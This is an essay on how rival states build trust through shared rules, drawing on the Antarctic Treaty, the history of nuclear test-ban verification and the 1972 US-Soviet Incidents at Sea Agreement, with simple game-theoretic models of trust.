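# Building trust between rival states through shared rules on science and technology

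## What trust between rival states is, and what a shared rule can do for it

Rival governments have often written common rules for technologies that both fear, first for nuclear energy, later for biology, and in recent years for AI. Political scientists who study such rules define trust as one state's belief that another would return its cooperation rather than exploit it. They disagree about whether common rules produce this belief or only let states cooperate without much of it. The difference matters in practice because a government that mistakes cooperation under inspection for trust will expect goodwill to continue after the inspections end.

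### The Antarctic Treaty

In 1957 and 1958 scientists from twelve countries worked in Antarctica under the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month programme of coordinated research on the Earth. The countries included the United States and the Soviet Union, as well as Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom, whose territorial claims on the continent overlapped. In *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, Eisenhower proposed continuing this kind of cooperation after the programme ended, and in May 1958 he invited the other eleven governments to negotiate. His Joint Chiefs of Staff had misgivings about including the Soviets. According to Muntean (2025), in *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*, the argument for including them was that they were already in Antarctica and would stay even if they were not invited. Diplomats met sixty times in private before the formal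 conference opened, and the twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959.

*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), in the United Nations' treaty series, bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests under Article I. Under Article IV, no country gives up its territorial claims, but nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. Article VII lets each of the twelve original parties send observers to any station on the continent at any time, and requires each to give the others advance notice of its expeditions, stations and any military personnel it brings. Article IX commits them to meet regularly and recommend further measures. This is shared rule-making in a full sense, because rivals draft the rules together, apply them to one another and keep revising them.

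### Trust, compliance and fear

The US Senate approved the treaty by 66 votes to 21. Muntean reports that the opponents doubted Soviet good faith.

Andrew Kydd, the political scientist behind the standard models of trust between states, treats trust as a probability. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) uses a version in which trust is the probability a state assigns to its counterpart being "benign", meaning that the counterpart would rather return cooperation than take advantage of it. A state with a trust level of 0.7 thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its counterpart is benign.

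The other is confidence in compliance, the belief that a rival is keeping a particular rule, whatever its motives. A senator could think that the Soviet leaders would exploit any opening they found and still feel sure that a given Soviet station held no missiles, because American observers had walked through it. The U.S. Department of State's *483. Editorial Note* records that three Americans and an interpreter made such visits to French, New Zealand and Soviet stations in January 1964. Their report could raise a reader's confidence in compliance a good deal without changing the reader's trust.

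Kydd's definition of trust as a probability allows trust to rise from 0.2 to 0.4 while both sides keep hedging, or taking precautions in case the other cheats. Increases of that size are probably the most anyone should look for between rivals. On a stricter view, such a probability hardly counts as trust, because states trust each other only once they stop hedging. This view has some merit, since a government's precautions are harder to fake than its speeches. By that test, however, the parties to the Antarctic Treaty have never trusted each other. In January 2026 American officials arrived unannounced at Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations, the sixteenth American inspection in Antarctica by Polar Journal's count. Inspection there is partly routine, and a test that treats every precaution as distrust would fail to distinguish Australia, a close ally of the United States, from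 Russia.

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so two states with no wish to attack each other can end up in an arms race. Antarctica came close to this in the 1950s. Shapley, in *Antarctic Treaty*, traces the immediate impetus for the treaty to Australia, whose government feared that the Soviets would keep their stations in the Australian sector and then claim it. In 1955 the Australian minister R. G. Casey called Soviet plans for regular flights "most menacing", while Soviet writers warned of western imperialists on the ice. Beck, in *Fifty years on*, argues that no government much wanted to militarise the continent, and that each mainly wanted to deny it to the rival bloc. He quotes John Heap, who spent nearly thirty years on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office, as saying that altruism played no part in the negotiators'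 thinking. Heap thought they gained little from the treaty but stood to lose a good deal without it.

Much of the equipment that governments worry about is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military (or otherwise harmful) uses. The treaty permits military personnel and equipment in Antarctica for scientific research. The Soufan Center (2026), a security think tank, reports, for example, that four of China's research stations there can serve as reference stations for the country's BeiDou satellite navigation network, and that a fifth is to have a ground station that might also collect signals intelligence from Australia and New Zealand. An inspector can see that a station has a satellite dish, but it is much harder to find out who reads the data and why.

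Verification is the collection and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps a rule. On-site inspection is verification carried out by foreign or international inspectors at the place itself. A confidence-building measure, which is less demanding, is a notification, visit, data exchange or contact meant to reduce fear and misreading, usually without limiting anyone's arms. The Antarctic system combines inspection with a confidence-building measure, the duty of advance notice, and the inspections have worked better. Muntean, who led an American inspection team in 2020, described the record for CSIS, a Washington think tank, in *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*. His team gave the first station about 36 hours' warning, saw every part of the three stations it visited, and found no weapons. But only 10 of the 29 states with a vote had filed their annual report in each of the ten years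 to 2023, China had filed nothing between 2017 and 2022, and almost no party reported on military personnel and equipment, although the treaty itself requires it.

### How much trust cooperation needs

Suppose a state must decide once whether to cooperate with a rival, and cannot tell whether the rival is well-meaning or hostile. Yoder and Haynes, following Kydd, give the two kinds of state these payoffs:

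| Outcome for the state | Well-meaning state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

The two kinds differ only in the top two rows. A well-meaning state likes mutual cooperation best, and a hostile one would rather exploit.

A well-meaning state's trust, *t*, is the probability that the other state is also well-meaning rather than hostile. We assume that a well-meaning partner will cooperate and a hostile one will not. Cooperating brings the state 2 with a well-meaning partner and −1 with a hostile one, so its average payoff is 2*t* − (1 − *t*), or 3*t* − 1. Refusing brings it 1 with a well-meaning partner and 0 with a hostile one, so its average payoff is *t*. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as refusing when 3*t* − 1 is at least *t*,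 that is, when *t* is at least 0.5.

If the two states adopt a rule with inspections that catch a violation early, the victim has time to respond, and its loss from being exploited falls from 1 to 0.25. Cooperation now brings 2*t* − 0.25(1 − *t*), which is at least *t* whenever *t* is 0.2 or more. A state can therefore sensibly cooperate even if it thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that its rival is well-meaning.

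In general, *t* must be at least *L*/(*L* + *G*). *L* is what a state loses if the other exploits it, compared with no cooperation, and *G* is what a well-meaning state gains by returning cooperation instead of exploiting it. In the example, *G* is 1 throughout, and inspections reduce *L* from 1 to 0.25. If *L* were 3, the state would need trust of 0.75.

Each side has to pass this test. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse a game of the same form and find that if either party thinks it likely enough that the other is a bad type, both choose conflict, even when both would have preferred peace. A shared rule therefore has to reassure the more fearful state, because reassuring only the other one would not prevent conflict.

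Nobody has measured *L* for any real treaty, and the numbers above only illustrate the mechanism. Still, the mechanism may help explain why Antarctica was a comparatively easy place to begin. A state that wrongly trusted its rivals there had less to lose than it would have had in Berlin. American newspapers wrote in 1959 about Soviet launching pads on the ice, but Beck notes that the missiles and submarines of the day lacked the range, and that Antarctic conditions would have made any base very hard to run.

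### What a rule can change

A shared rule can reduce how much trust cooperation requires, give each state evidence about the other, and create working relationships that outlast the bargain that started them.

The calculation concerns only the trust needed to cooperate. A state with trust of 0.3 refuses to cooperate before the rule and cooperates after it, though its opinion of the rival has not changed. If the inspections end, *L* returns to 1, the bar returns to 0.5, and the state pulls out. An outside observer who sees two enemies working together may well conclude that they have come to trust each other, and much praise for arms control as a builder of trust seems to rest on this confusion. The *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which hosted the treaty's 2026 meeting, calls transparency "the foundation of trust among Parties". In the terms used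 above, transparency first supports confidence in compliance, which may or may not lead to trust.

To trust a rival more, a state needs evidence, meaning behaviour that a well-meaning state is more likely to show than a hostile one. Suppose a government starts with trust of 0.4. It thinks there is a 0.9 probability that a well-meaning rival would open a certain laboratory to inspectors, and a 0.3 probability that a hostile rival would. If the rival opens the laboratory, then by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, trust should rise to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18), or about 0.67. If a hostile rival would have been just as likely to open the laboratory, trust should stay at 0.4.

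The literature on trust between states emphasizes costly signals, which are acts that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other with such signals, provided that they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation.

The Antarctic inspections of 1964 were a weak signal by this standard, because a hostile Soviet government with nothing to hide at a polar station would have let the Americans in too. The earlier Soviet decision to accept inspection was stronger evidence, because Moscow opposed foreign inspectors nearly everywhere else and the treaty set a precedent against that position. Herman Phleger, who led the American negotiators, told the Senate that the inspection articles would provide practical experience for later agreements,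 including on nuclear testing. A rule can also produce evidence that lowers trust. Because a rule requires annual reports, CSIS could treat China's missing ones as a reason to question Chinese motives.

A shared rule can reduce the trust that states need or give them evidence about each other, but these two aims can conflict. Suppose a hostile state gains 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting the other side, and better inspections cut that 2 to 0.8. If it expects the other side to cooperate, it will now keep the rule too, purely out of self-interest. This is excellent for preventing war, but hostile and trustworthy states now behave alike, so their good behaviour doesn't show which kind they are. A very well policed rule may run smoothly for decades and leave the parties knowing almost nothing about what each would do without it.

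Paul Berkman, writing in the same collection of anniversary essays as Beck, locates the treaty's originality in its continuing consultation, through which governments adjust their solutions as circumstances change. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game theory gives this view some support. They distinguish mistrust (uncertainty about the other side's preferences or capabilities), misperception (an imperfect view of what the other side did) and misunderstanding (uncertainty about how the other side saw one's own acts or how far it trusts one now). Their example is Taiwan. At a security conference in 2022, the American defence secretary said that China had changed its policy, while the Chinese defence minister said that outside forces were changing the status quo. In their repeated game, the parties eventually return to cooperation if both know that a misperception has occurred, but if only one of them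 knows, a single error can trap them in lasting conflict. Officials who meet every year and can ask what the other side intended by a move have at least a chance of making such an error known to both sides.

Before the 1964 inspections in Antarctica, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the American inspectors to remember that every state active there had been friendly and cooperative, and that the United States wanted to keep it that way. In 2012, when relations were warmer, Americans and Russians carried out two inspections together.

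The relationships have since weakened, though the meetings continue. According to the Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg*, Russia and Ukraine still sat as equals at the 2026 meeting and exchanged pointed remarks about the war without stopping the proceedings. Many other delegations had orders to limit or avoid contact with the Russians, which makes compromise harder in a body that decides by consensus. The meeting failed to agree on any of three applications for voting status, from Canada, Belarus and Türkiye. These strains have not broken the ban on military activity, but they suggest that an institution can last much longer than the personal dealings that once made it useful.

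The treaty does not seem to have made the superpowers trust each other more in general. The British ambassador, Harold Caccia, hoped at the signing that it would be a good omen for other disputes, but within five months the Soviets had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the crises over Berlin and Cuba followed. Better relations may have led to the treaty rather than resulted from it. Beck gives some of the credit to a thaw that had already begun, with progress in the nuclear talks at Geneva and Nikita Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959. Later negotiators did borrow from the treaty's method. *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019), a historical article, traces how American officials first treated the ban as an isolated matter and soon saw uses for it elsewhere, though differences between regions limited how much could be copied.

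### The objection from offensive realism

Offensive realists, most prominently John Mearsheimer, think most of this effort is wasted. They argue that no authority above states will rescue one that misjudges a rival. Because states can never be certain of one another's intentions and put survival first, a rational state plans for the worst and gathers what power it can, as do its rivals. In their view, states cooperate when it suits both sides, but the cooperation does not last.

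Offensive realists also dispute the idea that states can signal good intentions, with an argument that Yoder and Haynes call the "Goldilocks problem". When a state is very afraid, restraint exposes it to attack, so even a well-meaning government will not risk the signal. When the state is fairly safe, it gives up little by showing restraint, so a hostile government will show restraint too while it waits for a better opportunity. On this account, rivals can't take a safe state's restraint as proof of good intentions. The well-policed rule described above is an example of this second case.

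One reply is that states don't need certainty. In the calculation, a state needed trust of 0.5, or 0.2 with inspections, and planning for the worst amounts to setting *t* at zero whatever the evidence. Yoder and Haynes argue that offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational states, because a rational actor cannot throw away information. I think their logic is right, but offensive realists have a better argument than the one about certainty. If exploitation means losing a war, *L* might be 99 on the same scale, and the state would need trust of 0.99, which is near-certainty. The dispute is then about how large *L* is for a given technology and how far inspection can reduce it, and the answer for polar stations need not hold for missiles. As for the Goldilocks problem, Kydd's two-round model implies that well-meaning states can always find a first step of the right size, though when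 Yoder and Haynes tested this on people in a laboratory, the effect was real but much smaller than the model predicts.

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) presents a more difficult version of the problem, in which cooperation fails even if each of two states is certain that the other is well-meaning. The states are uncertain whether military technology favours attack or defence. Even a peaceful state does best to strike first if it favours attack, while both do best to cooperate if it favours defence. Each state has its own slightly imprecise information about which is true.

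A state whose reading only just favours defence worries that its rival's reading favours attack, so it refuses to cooperate. A state with a slightly more reassuring reading knows this and thinks there is about an even chance that its rival's reading is less reassuring than its own, so it refuses too. The same reasoning applies to each more reassuring reading in turn, so even states that are certain the technology favours defence, and certain that their rivals are certain of it, refuse to cooperate. In the only equilibrium, no state ever cooperates. Acharya and Ramsay then let the states talk before they act, and show that in many situations talking does not help.

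Yoder and Haynes object that the model allows only talk, so its result does not cover costly signals. The model's own assumptions also provide a second way to avoid the result. In the model's simplest versions, the chain of refusals occurs only if a state needs better than even odds before it will cooperate, which in the notation above means that *L* is larger than *G*. If inspections lower *L* to 0.25 while *G* stays at 1, a state will cooperate at a one-in-five chance. It then has no reason to refuse at a one-in-two chance, and the theorem no longer applies.

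The chain also depends on each side assessing the technology privately. If experts from both countries take measurements together and sign the same finding, the two governments share one assessment, and each knows that the other has seen it.

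## Scientists and the nuclear test ban, 1958 to today

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to write a joint assessment of whether they could detect secret nuclear tests. Their governments had not yet agreed to stop testing, or even on what the meeting was for.

Public pressure for a ban came from fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Moscow wanted to stop testing first and arrange controls later, because it regarded inspectors without a treaty as spies. Washington wanted the controls first, because it thought a closed society could test in secret. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, trace some of the later trouble to Eisenhower's description of technical studies as "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually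 into effect". The Soviets took this to mean that a ban was coming and the experts would handle the formalities. The Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a ban was feasible. So Moscow sent a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, to the experts' talks, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

### The Geneva network

The Conference of Experts ran from 1 July to 21 August. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, describes one Western team, drawn from four countries, facing separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the sea. Deep underground tests were harder to detect because they give off no signal except seismic waves, and the experts had data from only one such test, the American Rainier test of 1957. Its yield, or explosive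 energy, was 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT.

The scientists had one accepted way to tell a bomb from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. Western experts pointed out that anyone could reverse a station's reading by switching a few wires, and they refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

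The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equal to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. Sir William Penney, who led the British, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he expected to identify 90 per cent of events at five kilotons. The conference recommended a system similar to Penney's. The Soviets estimated that it would leave 20 events unexplained each year, and the Americans estimated 100. The West wanted inspectors to visit the site of every unexplained event. The Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The experts did not settle the question.

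After seven weeks of work, the scientists had agreed on a design, but it relied on evidence from a single underground explosion. Time also reported a theory, which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles attributed to some Western experts, that the talks had unintentionally made Moscow less keen to stop testing because the friendly exchanges had shown Soviet scientists how far behind they were.

### New data from Nevada

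In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the design of the Geneva network no longer worked. Underground tests in Nevada the previous October, Hardtack II, suggested that the network would reach its 90 per cent standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton blasts.

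Soviet delegates first refused to discuss the data, saying that the Americans had used seismometers other than those the conference had specified. Their later objections were stronger. Only two of the eight tests had produced usable signals, and the Americans had averaged in readings from 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves. Including those readings made the blasts look smaller and the number of comparable earthquakes look larger.

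Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, showed that a tester could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a very large cavity, so that the surrounding rock springs back instead of being crushed. In theory, this "decoupling" could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Hans Bethe, who helped present the idea in Geneva, recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned". They asked why a country serious about a ban would spend money on ways around it.

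Their suspicion had some basis. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that the American officials who heard about the Hardtack data also discussed which issue would look best in public if the talks collapsed. One view was that controls would serve well. The data may still have been an honest mistake. Romney put 100 to 500 of the confusing earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China, and by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true figure was about zero. To Moscow, however, an honest revision would have looked the same as a manufactured obstacle, because the new numbers came from American instruments after the bargain and favoured the American case.

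The Americans were equally unwilling to believe Soviet data. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kyrgyzstan and reported that the seismic signal matched that of a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Latter rejected the report because it came without "any confirmatory details". Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, find the Soviet report understandable in light of later knowledge. The ground in that part of Asia carries seismic waves far better than the ground under Nevada, and this difference became the centre of a quarrel in the 1980s.

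### How many inspections

In 1960 the Americans accepted a fixed annual quota of on-site inspections instead of a visit to every suspicious event. By 1961 they were asking for twenty a year in the Soviet Union, which was offering three. By early 1963 Kennedy was asking for eight to ten and Khrushchev was offering two or three.

Better seismology explains much of the change in the number of inspections the United States wanted. New earthquake records lowered the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, of which only 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. The number of inspections the Soviet Union would accept hardly changed, because it had never been a technical estimate. Moscow said openly that the number was a political matter and that the West would use inspections for espionage. The calculation in the previous section counted only the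 benefit of inspection to the state that fears being cheated. The inspected state also loses some secrecy, and the two governments could not use seismic data to decide how much loss was too much.

Meanwhile, an informal halt in testing that had held since late 1958 broke down. On 28 August 1961 the American negotiator offered to extend the proposed ban to small underground tests. Three days later the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it began a series that it had evidently been preparing in secret for some time. Such preparation during a voluntary halt was fairly strong evidence against trusting the Soviet Union. The American weapons laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case this looked like preparation for a test.

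The best new idea came from the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met as private individuals. The conferences were an early form of track-two dialogue, or unofficial talks between experts from rival states. At the 1962 meeting in London, three Americans and three Soviets proposed placing sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed black boxes, inside the countries that were testing. Sealing the stations would reduce the need to trust the host's staff. After the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow adopted the idea, named three sites and agreed to let international personnel help install the equipment. The Americans wanted at least seven stations and, more importantly, they wanted inspections as well, while Moscow offered the boxes as a substitute for inspections.

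In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow gave up on a full ban. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, tried to meet Soviet colleagues but heard that they were all away or unavailable. The negotiators agreed instead on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no inspectors or control commission, because each side could monitor those environments with its own equipment. The nuclear powers then carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades. By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismic monitoring had reached the standard the United States demanded in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. A full ban still didn't follow, which suggests that doubts about detection were not the only obstacle.

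### Turning a magnitude into kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited Soviet and American underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Senate did not approve it for sixteen years, though both governments said they were complying. During the 1980s the American government accused the Soviets of "likely" violations, and the dispute was over how to calculate a bomb's yield from a distance.

van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain the two steps. Seismologists first measure the fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, at many stations. At each one they compute log(*A*/*T*) + *C*, where *A* is the height of the wave in nanometres, *T* is the length of one cycle in seconds, and *C* corrects for distance. The average is the magnitude, *m*. They then convert *m* into a yield, *Y*, with a formula fitted to earlier tests of known yield. The American government kept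 its own formula secret, but Khalturin and colleagues give the published relations for the two main test sites, with *Y* in kilotons:

- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A Soviet test that registers magnitude 6.0 would be a gross violation under Nevada's formula but legal under the Semipalatinsk formula. Nevada's formula gives a log *Y* of (6.0 − 3.92)/0.81, or 2.57, which is a yield of about 370 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives a log *Y* of (6.0 − 4.45)/0.75, or 2.07, which is about 117 kilotons.

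| Magnitude | Yield by Nevada's formula | Yield by the Semipalatinsk formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | 11 kilotons | 2.5 kilotons |
| 6.0 | 370 kilotons | 117 kilotons |
| 6.08 | about 465 kilotons | about 150 kilotons |

The bottom row shows a Soviet test exactly at the limit, which Nevada's formula makes look three times too large. The top row shows the magnitude that both governments had been prepared to accept as a threshold in 1960. Neither side knew that this threshold would have limited the Soviets at their main site to about a quarter of the yield allowed to the Americans in Nevada. Other published coefficients change the figures but not the conclusion. Using those in the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), magnitude 6.0 corresponds to about 300 kilotons in Nevada and 103 at the Soviet site.

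The cause is the Earth's upper mantle, which is unusually hot under Nevada and absorbs much of a wave's energy. The rock under Kazakhstan is cooler and absorbs less. American seismologists had known about the problem since the mid-1960s, when they applied Nevada's formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska and got 300 kilotons. So nobody disputed that Soviet readings needed a correction, but without yields from the Soviet site, seismologists could argue for years about how large it should be.

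Random error in the seismic readings made the problem worse. A magnitude reading 0.1 too high raises the estimated yield by about 36 per cent, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would appear to be 204 kilotons. If a country tests close to the limit, some of its tests will seem to exceed the limit even when none do.

### Measuring together

Meanwhile, several groups had kept scientists from the two blocs in contact. One was the Group of Scientific Experts, which the disarmament conference in Geneva set up in 1976 on a Swedish proposal. Its seismologists, from East, West and neutral countries, worked out how states could pool their seismic data, and tried out the system worldwide in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. The group had no authority to judge whether anyone was cheating, which probably helped it survive the tensions of the early 1980s.

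In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. Americans had asked for stations on Soviet soil since 1958, and a private organisation obtained them while the governments were still arguing. In September 1987 the partners recorded three chemical explosions of known size in Kazakhstan. Two charges of nine tons registered magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, close to the 3.15 that Khalturin and colleagues calculate as the maximum for a charge of that size in hard rock. The third, of 20 tons, registered only 2.7 because it blew out of the ground, and the formula applies only to contained explosions.

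Chemical blasts of this size were thousands of times smaller than the tests in dispute, and Latter's 1960 objection still applied to any yield that only the tester reported. In the same year as the blasts, weapons scientists from both countries joined the diplomats in Geneva. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts their proposal that each country explode one nuclear device at its own site while both sides measured the yield there. The main American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed gives the yield, so no distant seismic readings are needed. The Nevada test took place in August 1988 and the Kazakh one in September.

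The method directly addressed the two sides' dispute. If both teams measure about 117 kilotons at a blast of magnitude 6.0, nobody can defend a formula that gives 370. A later seismic estimate for the September test was 112 kilotons, whereas Nevada's formula would have given more than 350. In June 1988 the two governments had also exchanged yields from past tests, as they had promised in the 1974 treaty. Van der Vink and Paine report that, even with the best available correction, estimates for a few Soviet tests were still above 150 kilotons, but that all of them were within the scatter expected from tests at or below the limit.

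The two sides then agreed on detailed verification rules, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990. Analysts disagree about why it took so long. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), published by the Berlin research institute SWP, attributes the delay to allegations of cheating and mutual distrust. Van der Vink and Paine think the American government exaggerated the uncertainties because it wanted to go on testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, so he was hardly neutral, but the sequence of events supports him. The United States declined to join a Soviet halt in testing that began in 1985, and when the yield question was settled, it said it would need an indefinite period before considering further limits.

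Joint measurement therefore built confidence that one rule was being followed. It is much harder to say whether it also raised trust, because Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy on many fronts and inspectors were starting to visit missile bases under a separate treaty. The working relationships it left helped the weapons laboratories begin wider exchanges after 1991.

### A working network without a treaty in force

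The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Bill Clinton signed it with the pen Kennedy had used for the partial ban, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Its monitoring system includes sensors for sound waves and radioactive particles, as well as 170 seismic stations, the same number as in one 1960 version of the Geneva network. Richards and Zavales expect the 50 primary stations alone to do significantly better than the 1960 designers expected of all 170.

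The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO (2026), reports that 307 of the planned 337 monitoring facilities were running by February 2026, and that the network could identify tests of about 500 tons or more. The network has detected all six tests that North Korea has declared. For explosions of this size, governments that distrust one another use the same readings and can largely settle whether anyone is testing.

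The treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly over doubts about verification. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to put itself on an equal footing with the United States. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, Moscow blames the deadlock on American reluctance to accept international limits. The monitoring stations can work without the treaty being in force, but the existing disputes are about explosions too small for them to identify, and on-site inspections cannot take place until the treaty is in force.

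On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear testing because other countries were testing. Three days later his energy secretary said that the tests would be "non-critical explosions", which the treaty allows (Arms Control Association, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*, 2025). On 6 February 2026 an American under secretary of state told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, muffled in a cavity. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated the treaty. China denied it and accused Washington of inventing a pretext for its own tests.

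Both sides could cite the same monitoring organisation. Its head, Robert Floyd, first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which China's ambassador in Vienna cited this statement against the Americans. On 17 February Floyd added that the network had recorded two very small events, twelve seconds apart, and that the data alone could not show what caused them.

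Washington puts the signal at magnitude 2.75 and, according to SWP, estimates a yield of ten tons. The two formulas above would give about 5 tons for Semipalatinsk ground and 36 tons for Nevada, though neither is based on explosions in Chinese rock or on blasts this small. SWP reasons that a cavity could have reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, making the true yield 200 to 400 tons, which would be too powerful for the experiments the treaty allows. But this assumes there was a cavity, which is disputed. Without one, the signal would also fit ten tons of ordinary explosive.

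SWP also suggests that the second event was the cavity collapsing. Floyd's coordinates for the two events count against this because they are nearly 60 kilometres apart, although the error in locating such faint signals may be large. Experts also disagree about where the events took place. SWP puts them under China's old test site at Lop Nur, while JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Tokyo research institute, finds that Floyd's coordinates lie well over 100 kilometres from the site. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological foundation, found wave patterns that could fit an explosion or an earthquake and said that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive.

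An inspection team could look for evidence on site, but inspections cannot begin until nine more states, including China and the United States, ratify the treaty. Meanwhile, the Americans are studying the cavity problem on their own. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes a chemical blast they set off to learn how to recognise a muffled test. The results may improve American estimates, but China has no more reason to accept them than the Soviet Union had to accept the Hardtack data in 1959.

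An alternative is for the nuclear powers to take measurements together again. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, urges them to agree on voluntary measures at their former test sites before the treaty enters into force. The association and others proposed this in 2005, but some governments called it premature. The Biden administration later invited observers from China, Russia, Britain and France to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined.

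## The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

Evidence of incidents at sea was clearer than the faint signals in disputes over nuclear tests, which each government could interpret in its own way. A captain could see a rival warship cut across the bow, which happened often between American and Soviet ships in the 1960s. In 1972 the two governments agreed on rules to make this less common, and officers from the two navies met to review those rules in most of the next fifty years.

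### Encounters before the agreement

During the 1950s the dangerous encounters were mostly in the air. American planes flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to locate radars, and Soviet fighters shot some of them down. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) cites one count of more than 200 American airmen lost. Satellites later took over much of this surveillance, while the Soviet navy, until then a coastal force, began operating in the open ocean. It first sent intelligence ships disguised as trawlers, which manoeuvred close to American aircraft carriers to watch and obstruct them. Warships followed as the fleet grew.

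*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes low passes by aircraft, deliberate bumping of ships, and mock attacks. In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan as the destroyer tried to keep them away from a carrier's flight operations. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the carrier Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's whole crew.

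Most of what historians know about these encounters comes from Americans. In a review of *Incidents at Sea* by David Winkler, the leading historian of the subject, McKinney (2019) notes that Winkler reached almost every important American participant but used hardly any Russian sources. Soviet captains may well have thought the Americans started most of the trouble.

The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Redden and Saunders think that fear of escalation mattered most to both sides. Earlier in 1970, more than 200 Soviet ships had taken part in a single exercise, and in such crowded waters one collision could draw in other ships before leaders had time to react. A Soviet interpreter also told the Americans privately that Soviet naval leaders doubted whether some of their young captains had the maturity or skill for close encounters at sea. Moscow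 therefore wanted a rule partly to restrain its own officers.

### What the agreement required

John Warner, the American secretary of the navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The Federation of American Scientists summarises its main provisions:

- Ships take steps to avoid collision and do not interfere with the other side's formations. A ship on surveillance keeps a safe distance from the ship it is watching.
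- Ships and aircraft do not simulate attacks on the other side, launch objects towards its ships or light up their bridges. Aircraft do not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Ships manoeuvring near each other use accepted international signals.
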